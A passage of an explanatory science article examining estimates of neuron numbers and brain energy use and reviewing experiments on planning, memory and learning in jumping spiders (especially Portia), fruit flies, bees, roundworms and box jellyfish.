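| Human, four men | 86 billion | Brain | Isotropic fractionator | Azevedo and colleagues |

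The worm's figure comes from *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* by White and colleagues (1986). The two honeybee figures come from Witthöft's work in the 1960s and a 2021 study of bees, wasps and ants by Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg. Counting cells in a dissolved bee brain gives about a third fewer than counting them in slices. In the fly, the dissolving method gives far more neurons than the connectome, so no single correction factor would fix all the insect counts. The honeybee's neuron count will remain uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 until somebody maps its whole brain.

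### The dispute over 86 billion

Scientists are far from being able to map a complete human brain, so the number of neurons in it is estimated from dissolved tissue. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) recounts that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981, then settled around 1991 on 100 billion, a round number that no study supported. In 2009, Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71.

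Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, objects that four brains can't support such an exact number. The 2009 paper gives the average, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest values, enough to work out all four counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The standard deviation is 8.1 billion. With four measurements, the margin for a 95 percent interval is 3.18 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of four, or about 13 billion, so the average for men like these could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion.

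The only other whole-brain counts that Goriely found add to the uncertainty. Lent's group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found between 62.1 and 72.1 billion neurons, with an average of 67.3 billion. The interval for that average runs from 61.5 to 73.1 billion, ending about where the men's interval begins.

None of the obvious explanations fully accounts for the difference in neuron count between the men and the women. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291, but scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion brings it only to 78.6 billion. Among the women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) also had more neurons than the heaviest (1,403 grams), with 72 billion against 63.3 billion. Age is an unlikely cause, because researchers now think that the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. There is no evidence that men's and women's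 brains of the same weight differ in neuron number. Goriely also suggests that undetected errors may differ between laboratories, for example because of how they dissect the brain or how long after death they do so.

Lent replied with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), which defends the method and stresses how hard such research is on postmortem human brains, but also recommends using the estimates cautiously. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld, who studies the history of cell counting, answered that people vary and that nobody should expect one number to fit everyone. The blog suggests that some of the women may have been malnourished because they were born during or shortly after the Second World War. The dates fit this explanation poorly, since the youngest was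 71 and the study appeared in 2013, which means none of them can have been born after 1942.

Some spread is expected because brains naturally vary, but that variation is also a reason to count more than nine of them. The evidence supports a total between 60 and 100 billion neurons and rules out the much higher and lower figures of the past. Counts of the cortex alone are no more certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies, using stereology or the isotropic fractionator, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Lennie used 19 billion to calculate firing rates, which is towards the upper end of this range.

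### How many neurons a jumping spider has

Cross and colleagues noted that there was no count of a jumping spider's neurons, and none seems to have appeared since. The estimates in circulation come from other spiders or have no traceable source.

The most useful count is of *Cupiennius salei*, a Central American wandering spider with a leg span of 10 centimetres or more. Its central nervous system is a single mass around the gullet. The part above the gullet, usually called the brain, has 50,900 cells, and the part below, which controls the legs, has about 49,000. Writers may therefore give the spider "tens of thousands" of neurons or 100,000, depending on whether they count the brain alone or the whole mass. Barth (2020), in *A spider in motion*, says the honeybee's brain has almost ten times as many neurons as the spider. That matches a comparison of 960,000 bee neurons with the spider's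 whole mass, but the ratio to the spider's brain alone would be about 19.

*Cupiennius* is much bigger than any jumping spider, but body size is a poor guide to neuron count. Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021), in *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, estimated neuron numbers in the orb-weaving spider *Leucauge mariana* from the volume of the brain's outer rind, where the cell bodies sit. In a newly hatched spiderling, the rind has a volume of 4.35 million cubic micrometres. A typical cell body, treated as a sphere 4.07 micrometres across, has a volume of 35.3 cubic micrometres. Dividing the rind's volume by the cell body's gives 123,000 neurons. The adult's rind has 20 times the volume of the spiderling's, but its cell bodies have 18 times the volume, so the estimate is 137,000. For a second species, *Anapisona simoni*, the same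 method gives 159,000 in spiderlings and 145,000 in adults.

These numbers are probably too high. The division assumes that cell bodies fill the rind completely, but randomly packed spheres fill only about 64 percent of a space. Correcting for this alone lowers the two *Leucauge* estimates to about 79,000 and 88,000. Cell diameter matters even more, because a 10 percent error in diameter changes the cell volume by about 30 percent. There is also little evidence on how well volume predicts cell number in arthropods. Barrett and Godfrey (2026) note in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* that researchers have rarely compared the two even in insects.

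*Rayforstia*, a spider from the same family as *Anapisona*, gives another reason for doubt. It is less than a millimetre long, and Propistsova, Makarova and colleagues (2023), in *Miniaturization does not change conserved spider anatomy*, estimate that it has about 34,700 neurons, 19,800 of them in the brain. Its central nervous system has half the volume of the *Leucauge* spiderling's, and its cell bodies are nearly the same size. If its rind makes up the same share of the tissue, the simple division would give about 70,000 neurons, twice the published figure.

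Press figures for jumping spiders add little. Upworthy's *Surprisingly smart jumping spiders can dream and recognize friends* gives about 100,000 neurons, which would fit the *Cupiennius* total. Figures of 500,000 to 600,000 also circulate, possibly from a comparison with cockroaches. An NZ Herald article says *Portia* has half as many neurons as a cockroach, and popular lists often put the cockroach's total at a million. Neither the article nor the lists are based on a count of jumping spider neurons.

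The higher figures could fit in a jumping spider. With cell bodies 4 micrometres across, 600,000 neurons would need a rind of only about 0.03 cubic millimetres, far smaller than a pinhead. But that would give a jumping spider about as many neurons as the lower honeybee count and several times as many as any spider researchers have examined. Jumping spiders devote a lot of brain tissue to vision, so they may well have more neurons than their size suggests. Evidence from other spiders suggests between 35,000 and 150,000 neurons in the whole central nervous system. A reasonable working figure is 100,000, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

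### Power per neuron

Herculano-Houzel found that glucose use per neuron is nearly constant in the six mammal species she studied. Converting it to watts, at 2.8 joules per micromole of glucose, makes it easier to compare with machines. The average neuron uses 0.24 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) in a mouse, 0.33 in a squirrel, 0.23 in a macaque and 0.25 in a human, and the average for all six species is 0.27. The mouse and human figures are close even though the human brain has more than 1,200 times as many neurons.

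Goriely criticizes researchers for building such scaling laws on uncertain human neuron counts, but the uncertainty makes little difference here. The women's brains weighed 1,291 grams and had 67.3 billion neurons on average, so at the same glucose use per gram, each neuron would use 0.28 nanowatts, well within the range for the other mammals. A bigger weakness is that the data cover only six species, all rodents or primates.

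Although the average is nearly constant, energy use per neuron also varies widely within each brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 0.70 nanowatts and one in the cerebellum about 0.04, a ratio of 17. The whole-brain average is similar across mammals partly because about 80 percent of their neurons are in the cerebellum, a share that varies little between species. Karbowski points out that neurons in larger brains tend to be larger, which ought to raise their energy use, but they also fire less often. The two effects may roughly cancel.

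Pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammalian neurons. Von Eugen and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, scanned awake pigeons with PET and calculated that each neuron uses 1.86 billionths of a micromole of glucose per minute, or about 0.09 nanowatts. A colder brain can't explain the difference, because pigeons are slightly warmer than mammals. If two groups of warm-blooded animals differ this much, there is little reason to assume that spiders share the mammalian value.

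Direct measurements from arthropods are scarce, and the best-known ones come from the eye. Work on blowflies by Howard, Blakeslee and Laughlin in 1987 led to an estimate that the retina takes about 8 percent of the energy a resting fly uses. Light-sensing cells are a poor model for the rest of the brain because they respond to light with continuous voltage changes instead of spikes, and ions leak through their membranes at a high rate whenever they are in use.

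Nobody seems to have measured how much power a spider's brain uses, so it has to be estimated from other animals. The human brain's 20 watts divided among its 86 billion neurons is 0.23 nanowatts each. At that rate, a spider brain with 100,000 neurons would use 23 microwatts (millionths of a watt), or 2 joules a day, the energy in about an eighth of a milligram of glucose.

This figure depends heavily on which average is used. It falls to 9 microwatts with the pigeon's value and to 4 with the value for the mammalian cerebellum, but is 70 with the value for the cortex. The uncertain neuron count widens the range further, since the same human average gives 8 microwatts for 35,000 neurons and 140 for 600,000.

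Temperature is one reason to expect less than 23 microwatts. A spider's body is about as warm as its surroundings, and chemical reactions in living tissue typically slow two- to threefold for every 10 degrees Celsius of cooling. At 27 degrees, a brain that used 23 microwatts at human body temperature would use roughly 8 to 12.

By Scientific American's round figures, a fruit fly has about 360 synapses per neuron and a human about 1,160. If a spider resembles a fly, each of its neurons should also use less energy on signalling than a human neuron does. But Karbowski found that synapses in the rat and cat cortex can use five or six times as much glucose as those in monkeys and humans. Small brains may therefore have fewer synapses per neuron but use more energy on each one. The estimate of 23 microwatts is good enough to show that a spider's brain runs on millionths of a watt, but not to support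 a precise efficiency ratio.

### What a memory costs a fly

Even when a nervous system uses this little energy, storing a memory can take enough of it to affect the animal's survival. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A Cost of Long-Term Memory in Drosophila*, compared two kinds of lasting memory in fruit flies. When flies learn to associate a smell with something unpleasant in sessions separated by rests, they form long-term memory, which requires new proteins. Without the rests, they form a less stable memory that requires no new protein.

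After training, the researchers exposed the flies to extreme stress, such as drying out. Flies that had formed long-term memory died sooner, while the less stable kind of memory had no detectable effect on survival. Both groups had gone through unpleasant training, which suggests that the harm came from storing the long-term memory. This may explain why flies have kept the less stable kind too.

Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, found that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events. Normally, slow rhythmic activity in two pairs of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, allows these memories to form. In starved flies, this rhythm disappeared. When the researchers activated the neurons during training, starved flies could form the memories but did not survive as long.

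The second experiment strengthens the case that this kind of learning uses energy, because the flies' brains stop it just when food runs short. But both experiments measured reduced survival, which depends on the whole body and can't be converted directly into joules used by the brain. The results also concern only the energy needed to store a memory, not the energy needed to use it afterwards. The energy savings after learning in Xue and colleagues' mice suggest that an animal may recover some of the storage energy later.

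## What jumping spiders have been shown to do

Jumping spiders (Salticidae) are the largest family of spiders, with more species than all the mammals. Most are less than a centimetre long. They usually hunt by day and without a web, stalking their prey and then pouncing, as Nelson (2023) describes in *A road map of jumping spider behavior*. The spider-hunting genus *Portia*, with 21 species in Africa, Asia and Australia, often enters the webs of its prey and risks being eaten itself.

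*Portia* changes its route depending on how dangerous its prey is. *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) describes how one species hunts spitting spiders, which squirt a sticky gum at attackers. It usually takes a detour to approach them from behind, but it walks straight towards females carrying eggs, which hold the eggs in their jaws and have to release them before they can spit. *Portia* might inherit a fixed response to the sight of eggs, so this behaviour alone does not show planning. Detour experiments test for planning more directly, and they rely on the spiders' good eyesight.

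### How jumping spiders see

A jumping spider usually has four pairs of eyes. The large front pair, called the principal eyes, sees colour and fine detail, but only in a patch 3 to 5 degrees wide, about the width of two fingers held at arm's length. Nelson reports that the sharpest of these eyes can distinguish objects 0.12 millimetres apart at a distance of 20 centimetres. Human vision is only about six times as sharp, even though the spider's eye is less than half a millimetre across. Muscles shift the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, so the spider can examine an object piece by piece without moving its head.

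The other three pairs, the secondary eyes, do not move, but together they see almost all the way around the spider. They are best known for detecting motion. When something moves to the side, the spider turns to face it and inspects it with the principal eyes. Nelson compares this way of seeing to standing in dim moonlight with a narrow torch. To act on the whole scene, the spider presumably has to remember what its principal eyes have already inspected.

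### Choosing between two routes

Research on detours began with a chance observation in a Queensland rainforest in 1987, which Cross recounts in *Comparative Cognition*. Robert Jackson and Stim Wilcox released a *Portia* on a tree trunk below another spider's web. She turned one way and then the other, and wandered off. After packing up their equipment, the researchers noticed her on a vine above the web. She lowered herself on a line of silk until she was level with the other spider, swung in and killed it.

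She might have found the vine by luck. To explain the shorter detours that other jumping spiders make, D. E. Hill suggested in 1979 that a spider with no straight path to its prey heads for whatever object will bring it closer. That simple rule would fail if the only route to the prey first led away from it.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, built such routes. They placed each spider on a platform 25 centimetres high, from which it could see a lure, a dead spider hanging from a human hair above a dish. Two poles stood on the floor below. Each pole led to a different dish along a raised path of bent metal rod, and only one dish had the lure. A hidden magnetic coil jiggled the lure until the jumping spider turned towards it. After climbing down, the spider could not see the lure again until it was well along the path.

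The researchers used 12 layouts. In some, the spider had to walk away from the lure to reach the correct pole, or pass the wrong pole on the way. The longest paths were about 1.4 metres, and the spiders were less than a centimetre long. Spiders that chose a pole usually chose the correct one. The researchers analysed the layouts in six pairs, and the preference for the correct pole was statistically significant in five.

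Fewer than half of the 624 spiders tested touched either pole, even at the best times of day. Most of the rest wandered around the floor and walked off. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can make out the route with enough confidence, but some spiders may not have been interested. The success rate applies only to the spiders that chose a pole.

Other jumping spiders ignored the walkways used with *Portia*, according to National Geographic (2016). To test more species, Cross and Jackson (*The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, 2016) set up a tower on a platform in a shallow pan of water, because the spiders dislike getting wet. From the top, a spider could see two boxes beyond jumping range, one with lures made from dead spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box.

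When the spider climbed down, the researchers emptied both boxes. To reach the place where it had seen prey, the spider first had to walk directly away from that place, and sometimes past the start of the wrong walkway. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and colleagues report a total of 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, or 94 percent correct.

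### Deciding whether to take a detour

In the experiments with two walkways, a detour was the only way to reach the prey. In their 2019 study, Cross and Jackson tested whether *Portia africana* takes a detour only when it needs one. They used juveniles 4 millimetres long and a single winding walkway 31.5 centimetres long. In half the trials, they added a causeway that led straight across the water to the prey. A wall hid the prey once the spider left the tower.

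With the causeway in place, 49 of 60 spiders went straight towards it and 11 went to the walkway. Without it, 38 of 60 went to the walkway and 22 went to the edge of the platform nearest the prey, where there was only water. The spiders took account of the causeway, but more than a third made the wrong choice when it was missing. Cross and Jackson see little sign that *Portia* has to suppress an urge to go straight at its prey, as dogs must in similar tests. But the 22 spiders at the water's edge suggest that some do have this urge.

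The study counted only spiders that seemed to have decided while on the tower, which meant looking at the important parts of the scene for at least four minutes and then walking directly to their choice. These criteria ruled out changes of plan on the way, but they also removed hesitant spiders from the results. Another 12 spiders left the apparatus when there was no causeway, so only about half of the spiders that went somewhere chose the detour.

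Only 12 of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway when they needed it reached the end within 45 minutes without turning back, while 41 of the 49 that chose the causeway crossed it. Cross and Jackson regard the choice of route as the spider's main decision. Their results are much stronger evidence that *Portia* can choose a route than that it can reliably follow one to the end.

### Planning or a simpler rule

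Together, the detour experiments exclude many explanations that do not involve planning.

| Simpler explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The spider walks towards the prey | The correct route sometimes began in the opposite direction |
| It keeps the prey in sight | The researchers hid or removed the lures |
| It takes the first route it reaches | Some spiders had to pass the wrong route first |
| It prefers one side | The researchers randomly chose which side had the prey |
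| It follows a scent | They treated the lures to remove odours and cleaned the apparatus between trials |
| It learned the route by trial and error | Each spider had one trial in an unfamiliar apparatus |
| It takes a walkway whatever it has seen | None of the 49 spiders shown only leaves in 2019 took the walkway |

The leaf control shows that the spiders recognised prey and that prey motivated them to travel. A spider with no interest in leaves has no reason to work out the route, so the control can't show how spiders do this.

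None of these controls excludes a rule about where to look. The spider could start with the prey, follow the horizontal line that leads from it, and keep looking along the connected parts until they reach the ground. It would then only have to remember that spot and walk there. This rule would lead the spider to the correct route in both two-route experiments, and to the causeway when there is one, since the causeway is the most direct line from the prey to the tower.

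The spiders' eye movements fit this idea reasonably well. *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders* (Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson, 2020) cites earlier observations that *Portia* and a New Zealand species look first at the prey and then at different parts of the route. Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule that explained when their spiders attempted a detour, but they looked for patterns in the layouts, such as whether a route ran clockwise or began by leading away from the prey. They concluded that studying how the spiders scan a scene would be more useful.

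Even a spider that follows lines with its eyes needs some memory, because it has to remember its choice after the prey disappears. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much it remembers, which might be just a spot to walk to or an internal representation of the scene, including the prey and the way to reach it. Cross and Jackson favour a representation. They contrast their view with the idea that *Portia* makes up for its small brain with simple rules, for which they cite Louise Barrett's 2011 book *Beyond the Brain*.

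A 1997 result suggests that the spider remembers more than a single location. Nearly half of the spiders that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of its first pole. Those on the correct route were much less likely to stop at that point, even though the lure was out of sight from both poles. The spiders could somehow tell that they had gone wrong. They may have remembered the layout, or only kept track of the lure's direction and noticed that the path led elsewhere.

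It is also uncertain how much a spider decides before leaving the tower. In a 2006 experiment by Tarsitano, which Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues describe, 19 of 26 *Portia* ended up on the side they had faced just before setting off, and the other 7 switched sides.

Other jumping spiders can complete a climbing route without favouring the routes that lead to prey. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues offered two New Zealand species two short routes and two long ones, with a dead fly at the end of one short route and one long route. Of the 53 *Trite planiceps*, 44 took a short route, but only 31 took a route with a fly, which is not significantly more than chance. The 63 *Marpissa marina* showed no clear preference for either short routes or flies. Choosing among four routes is harder than choosing between two, and the prey was out of sight for most of the journey, so the comparison with *Portia*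 is not exact. But all the *Trite* completed their routes, so an inability to climb does not explain why they didn't favour the routes with flies.

Another alternative to internal representation is that part of a spider's cognition takes place outside its brain. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, agree that spiders behave as if they plan routes, but think a spider's web and silk can be part of its cognitive system. Cross replies that silk cannot explain how *Portia* reacts when its prey changes while out of sight.

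### One, two, many

Researchers can test what an animal remembers with an expectancy-violation experiment. They show the animal a scene, hide it, change it and watch how the animal reacts when the scene reappears. A stronger or different reaction to the changed scene suggests that the animal noticed that it differed from what it had seen before. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (2021), these experiments usually measure how long infants, monkeys or parrots look at the scene. For *Portia*, Cross and Jackson instead recorded whether the spider continued its hunt.

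Cross and colleagues describe their first study, in which *P. africana* faced a lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid it for 90 seconds. Significantly fewer spiders attacked if the lure that reappeared was a different species or colour. Turning the same kind of prey to a new angle made no detectable difference, so the spiders were not merely checking whether the two views matched exactly. In trials without a change, the researchers still took the lure off its pin and put it back, so the disturbance itself cannot explain the drop in attacks.

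In the second study, published in 2017, the researchers changed the number of prey. The spider looked at a group of lures from one tower, then walked to a second tower to get closer. The second tower's opaque walls blocked its view as it climbed, and the researchers changed the scene during that time. The view was blocked for about a minute, according to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (2023). At the top, the spider could cross a ramp to the prey or abandon the hunt. Up to 21 minutes could pass between its first and second looks.

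Spiders were less likely to cross when the number of prey had changed from one to two, three or four, or from two to three, four or six. The reverse changes also made crossing less likely. Changes between three and four, or between three and six, had no significant effect. *Portia* therefore seems to distinguish one, two and "many" (three or more).

Finding more prey than before also put the spiders off, so they were not simply responding to the amount of food on offer. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey without changing the number had no detectable effect. A rough sense of quantity based on ratios would not explain the results either. The spiders reacted to changes between one and two and between two and four, but a change between three and six, which is the same ratio, went unnoticed or did not matter.

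It is hard to tell which of those it was. A hungry spider might see the difference between three and six but ignore it, since either is more than enough. "Many" therefore describes how *Portia* acted, and the spider may be able to see and remember differences between larger numbers that didn't affect its choice. The experiment also doesn't show counting in the ordinary sense, with numbers in order that can be added together. Cross and colleagues think the spider slowly picks out each prey item and stores a separate representation of it.

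These experiments are harder to explain with a rule about following lines, because the path stayed the same and only what was at its end changed. They show that the spider keeps some information about its prey for a minute or more, though the form of that information is still unknown.

### Trial and error in webs and in water

*Portia* also solves problems by trial and error. In another spider's web, it plucks and tightens the silk with any combination of its eight legs and two palps, the short limbs beside its mouth. Some of the vibrations this makes imitate those of a small trapped insect. *Portia* repeats a signal if it brings the response it wants from the web's owner, and otherwise tries others. This lets it hunt many kinds of spider without a fixed signal for each.

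Robert Jackson and his colleagues tested whether *Portia* would use the same strategy outside a web. They put a spider on a small island in a tray of water, surrounded by an atoll. The spider could leave by swimming the whole way or by leaping as far as it could and swimming the rest. The researchers randomly chose in advance which method would work. They then used a plastic scoop to make waves that helped the spider across if it used that method and pushed it back if it used the other.

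*Portia fimbriata* usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed. Cross and colleagues describe a later study of nine other species, in which seven did the same. Those seven all use trial and error to deceive spiders in webs. The other two, which are not known to hunt this way, showed no evidence of solving the problem. In the Philippines, *Portia* from a lowland rainforest with a wide range of prey relied more on trial and error, both in webs and in the island test, than members of the same species from a mountain pine forest.

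The island problem is the best evidence that *Portia* can apply a hunting skill to another task, because the test involved no prey and there is no sign that these spiders routinely cross water in the wild. But a spider could solve it with a very simple rule, repeating a choice that worked and switching after one that failed. With only two options and two attempts, the test cannot distinguish this rule from deeper understanding. The comparison between species is also weak because only two species failed, and they may differ from the others in ways unrelated to hunting.

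### Recognising movement and individuals

Walking animals move in a characteristic pattern, because the joints at either end of a limb segment stay the same distance apart. People can recognise this "biological motion" from dots marking the joints alone. De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*, showed that jumping spiders can distinguish it from random motion. Researchers had previously reported this ability only in vertebrates. The spiders turned more often towards the dots that moved randomly.

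*Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* (De Agrò, Rößler and Shamble, 2024) reports a test of which eyes were responsible. The researchers painted over different pairs of eyes in 179 *Menemerus semilimbatus* spiders. They held each spider by a magnet above a ball floating on air and tracked the ball's movement to measure how the spider tried to turn. Spiders that could see only with the front pair of secondary eyes turned more towards the biological motion. Those using only the rear pair, or both secondary pairs, showed no preference.

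The researchers suggest that the front secondary eyes respond to dots that move together but not to dots that move randomly, while the rear pair detect any moving cloud of dots. When no eyes are covered, a cloud of randomly moving dots would seem to vanish as it passed from the rear pair's view into the front pair's, and the spider would turn to see what happened. This would explain the 2021 result, but not why spiders using both pairs of secondary eyes showed no preference in 2024. The researchers think the screen arrangement or the covered principal eyes may have been responsible, or that the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

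Their model matters for the debate about representations because it reacts to something unexpected with only three layers of cells. It compares a delayed signal from one part of the spider's view with a new signal from the next part, so the spider needs no detailed picture of the missing object. A circuit like this could not easily explain the experiments on prey number, where the spider has to retain information for a minute or longer. But it is a reason not to assume that every surprised spider has a rich internal picture of what it expected.

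More recent work suggests that some jumping spiders remember one another. Dahl and Cheng (2025), in *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)*, let pairs of spiders see each other through transparent walls for seven minutes, separated them for three, and then showed each one either the same spider or a different one. The spiders stayed farther from a partner they had just seen than from a different one. This difference faded over three sessions.

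To test whether the spiders were simply getting tired, Dahl and Cheng repeated the experiment with 16 more spiders and ended it by pairing each one with a spider it had never met. Interest rose sharply, which tiredness cannot explain. The result suggests that the spiders remembered earlier partners for an hour or more. It does not show how they told them apart, and remembering size or markings might be enough. The evidence for this longer memory is also limited to one final meeting in each of eight pairs.

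Jumping spiders can also use sight to avoid bad-tasting prey. In *Color vision improves foraging success and accelerates reproduction in a jumping spider* (2026), redness was the only sign a spider had, before attacking, that a termite would taste bad. The researchers suggest that spiders deprived of colour cues may have learned to taste termites cautiously before attacking in earnest. They had seen this species do so with unfamiliar or risky prey, but did not test whether the spiders did so in the experiment.

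### How widely the findings apply

The central evidence on *Portia* comes from a small group of researchers. Robert Jackson took part in the detour, prey-number and island experiments, mostly with colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and some of the work took place at an insect research centre in Kenya. Reviews often retell these studies, but no independent laboratory seems to have repeated the main detour or prey-number experiments. It is somewhat reassuring that Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues, who also work at Canterbury, reported that two other species failed to choose the routes with prey. Separate groups studied motion and individual recognition, but they used other jumping spiders and tested different abilities.

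Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia*'s abilities are innate based on how little experience the animals had. In the 2019 detour study, for example, the spiders were the second generation raised in the laboratory and had never encountered that kind of prey, the apparatus or any other task that involved a detour or avoiding water. They therefore could not have practised the problem itself, but they may have learned something relevant when young from moving around their cages and catching live prey.

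An innate ability can still be flexible. The spider may inherit a way of inspecting a scene and choosing a route, but it does not inherit the route to a particular box, since the prey's position changes from trial to trial. Cross and colleagues describe this using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "Skinnerian" creatures, which try out actions and repeat the ones that work, and "Popperian" creatures, which work out what to do before acting. They think *Portia* can do both, using trial and error in the island experiment and planning ahead in the detours.

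*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) argues that researchers should base their starting assumption in cases like this on what is already known about the animal, including its brain, senses and way of life. *Portia* hunts varied and dangerous prey, has excellent eyesight and belongs to a group with relatively large brains for spiders. Complex cognition, such as planning, is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but only experiments can show whether the spider uses a detailed representation or a good rule for scanning.

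Nearly all the successes involve finding, judging or catching prey. The main exception is the island problem, and even there, species that already hunt by trial and error do best. Nobody has shown that *Portia* can use its route planning for a goal unrelated to hunting, such as finding a mate or a nest, or combine several new skills to solve a problem it has never faced.

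## What bees, flies and simpler animals can do

Some animals with far fewer neurons than a jumping spider can learn, while bees, which probably have several times as many, solve problems that nobody has tested spiders on. Ordering animals by neuron count shows roughly where each ability has been found, but not how many neurons it requires, because researchers have tested bees much more thoroughly than most other small animals.

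### Learning with hundreds or thousands of neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn to connect a taste with hunger. Worms normally crawl towards salt. *Plasticity of chemotaxis revealed by paired presentation of a chemoattractant and starvation* (Saeki, Yamamoto and Iino, 2001) reports that salt attracted worms much less after they had spent several hours on salty plates without food. Going hungry without salt had much less effect, as did eating in its presence, so neither hunger alone nor getting used to the taste can fully explain the change, and the worms must have linked salt with hunger.

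*Tripedalia cystophora*, a Caribbean box jellyfish about a centimetre across, lives among mangrove roots and must avoid hitting them. It has no central brain. Its eyes sit on four small structures called rhopalia, which also set the rhythm of its swimming. Only about 1,000 of its neurons are active at a time, according to Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn't Even Require a Brain*.

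Bielecki and colleagues (2023) put these jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The grey stripes had so little contrast that they resembled distant roots, and the jellyfish swam into them. Within seven and a half minutes, the animals were keeping about 50 percent farther from the wall on average and touching it half as often. They learned by combining what they saw with the feeling of the collision, according to a summary of the study in Neuroscience News, *Jellyfish Show Remarkable Learning Skills*.

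The researchers then trained isolated rhopalia, using a weak electrical pulse in place of the collision. After five sessions, the tissue responded to stripes it had previously ignored. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that the tissue became no more responsive than normal when the pulses and stripes did not go together, which suggests that the pulses had not simply made it more excitable. The commentary *Associative learning* (2023) notes that nobody had convincingly shown before this study that any animal in the group that includes jellyfish and corals could learn to do something for a desired outcome.

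The wasp *Megaphragma amalphitanum* has several thousand neurons and is a quarter of a millimetre long. It can fly, and it lays its eggs inside the eggs of thrips, which are also tiny insects. *Between extreme simplification and ideal optimization* describes how parasitic wasps use their antennae to find a host and judge whether it is suitable. *Megaphragma* does this even though most of its neurons have lost their nuclei.

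This is a lot of behaviour for so small a nervous system, but the evidence comes from observing how the wasp lives, and nobody seems to have tested whether it can learn. *Revision of the World Species of Megaphragma Timberlake* notes that the biology of most species in the genus is unknown. Inherited responses to a few smells might be enough to explain the behaviour. *A partial genome assembly of the miniature parasitoid wasp, Megaphragma amphalitanum* reports that the adult lives for only a few days, so it has little time to benefit from learning.

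### Places and directions in fruit flies

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and can learn locations as well as smells. In *Visual place learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Ofstad, Zuker and Reiser (2011) released flies onto a hot floor surrounded by a display of bars. One tile was cool but looked like the rest. Over ten trials, the flies got faster at finding the cool tile and took more direct routes to it.

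The researchers moved the tile between trials and turned the display to match, so the flies could not find the tile by following a scent or repeating the same movements. When the display gave no reliable information about the tile's position, the flies did not get better at finding it. In a final test without a cool tile, they searched mostly where it would have been relative to the bars. They were therefore using the display, but they didn't necessarily have a map of it. A fly could remember how the bars looked from the cool tile and move until the view matched.

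Flies can also remember a direction for a few seconds. Neuser and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a spatial orientation memory in Drosophila*, let flies walk towards a dark stripe, then removed it and briefly showed another stripe off to one side. The flies turned towards the new stripe. When that disappeared too, they usually turned back towards where the first had been, although no stripe was visible and walking straight ahead would not have taken them there. The task resembles a small part of *Portia*'s detour, in which the spider has to keep track of prey it can't see, but the fly does not have to choose a route.

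A male fly chasing a female keeps switching between two kinds of song. Coen and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic sensory cues shape song structure in Drosophila*, found that much of this variation depends on his distance from her and how both flies are moving. His courtship looks flexible because he responds to her from moment to moment, which requires good sensory feedback but no plan for the whole courtship.

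### Same or different

Honeybees can learn a rule about how two things are related and apply it to things they have never seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews the research that began with Giurfa's 2001 experiment. In that experiment, each bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, into a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and one with a different colour. The researchers put sugar water in the matching arm and varied which side it was on.

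After 60 training trials with only colours, bees saw black-and-white gratings for the first time and chose the one that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings could do the same with colours, and the rule also carried over between smells and colours. Other bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample.

Critics suggested this might only be flower constancy, the tendency of a foraging bee to stick with one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that a bee stays with a flower because it has found food there, whereas the sample in the maze offered none. Flower constancy also can't explain how bees learn to choose the stimulus that differs. The transfer tests rule out the possibility that the bees had simply memorised which colours led to sugar.

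Bees might not need a concept of sameness to choose an option that matches a sample, or one that differs from it. A sample that a bee has just seen or smelled may still feel familiar when it appears again, so the bee could learn to pick the more familiar option or the less familiar one. This would work with any colour, grating or smell, as long as the bee still remembered the sample, which it does for about five seconds. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* calls the bees' performance exceptional but leaves open whether it requires a matching concept or only learned associations.

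The bees may also have learned something useful before the experiment, because they were experienced foragers that flew freely outdoors. Giurfa notes that in some of these tasks bees choose at random at first, which is evidence against an existing preference but not against earlier experience that helped them learn. The same uncertainty applies to *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, a 2025 study of whether bees can match positions across different spatial layouts.

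### Number, zero and rhythm

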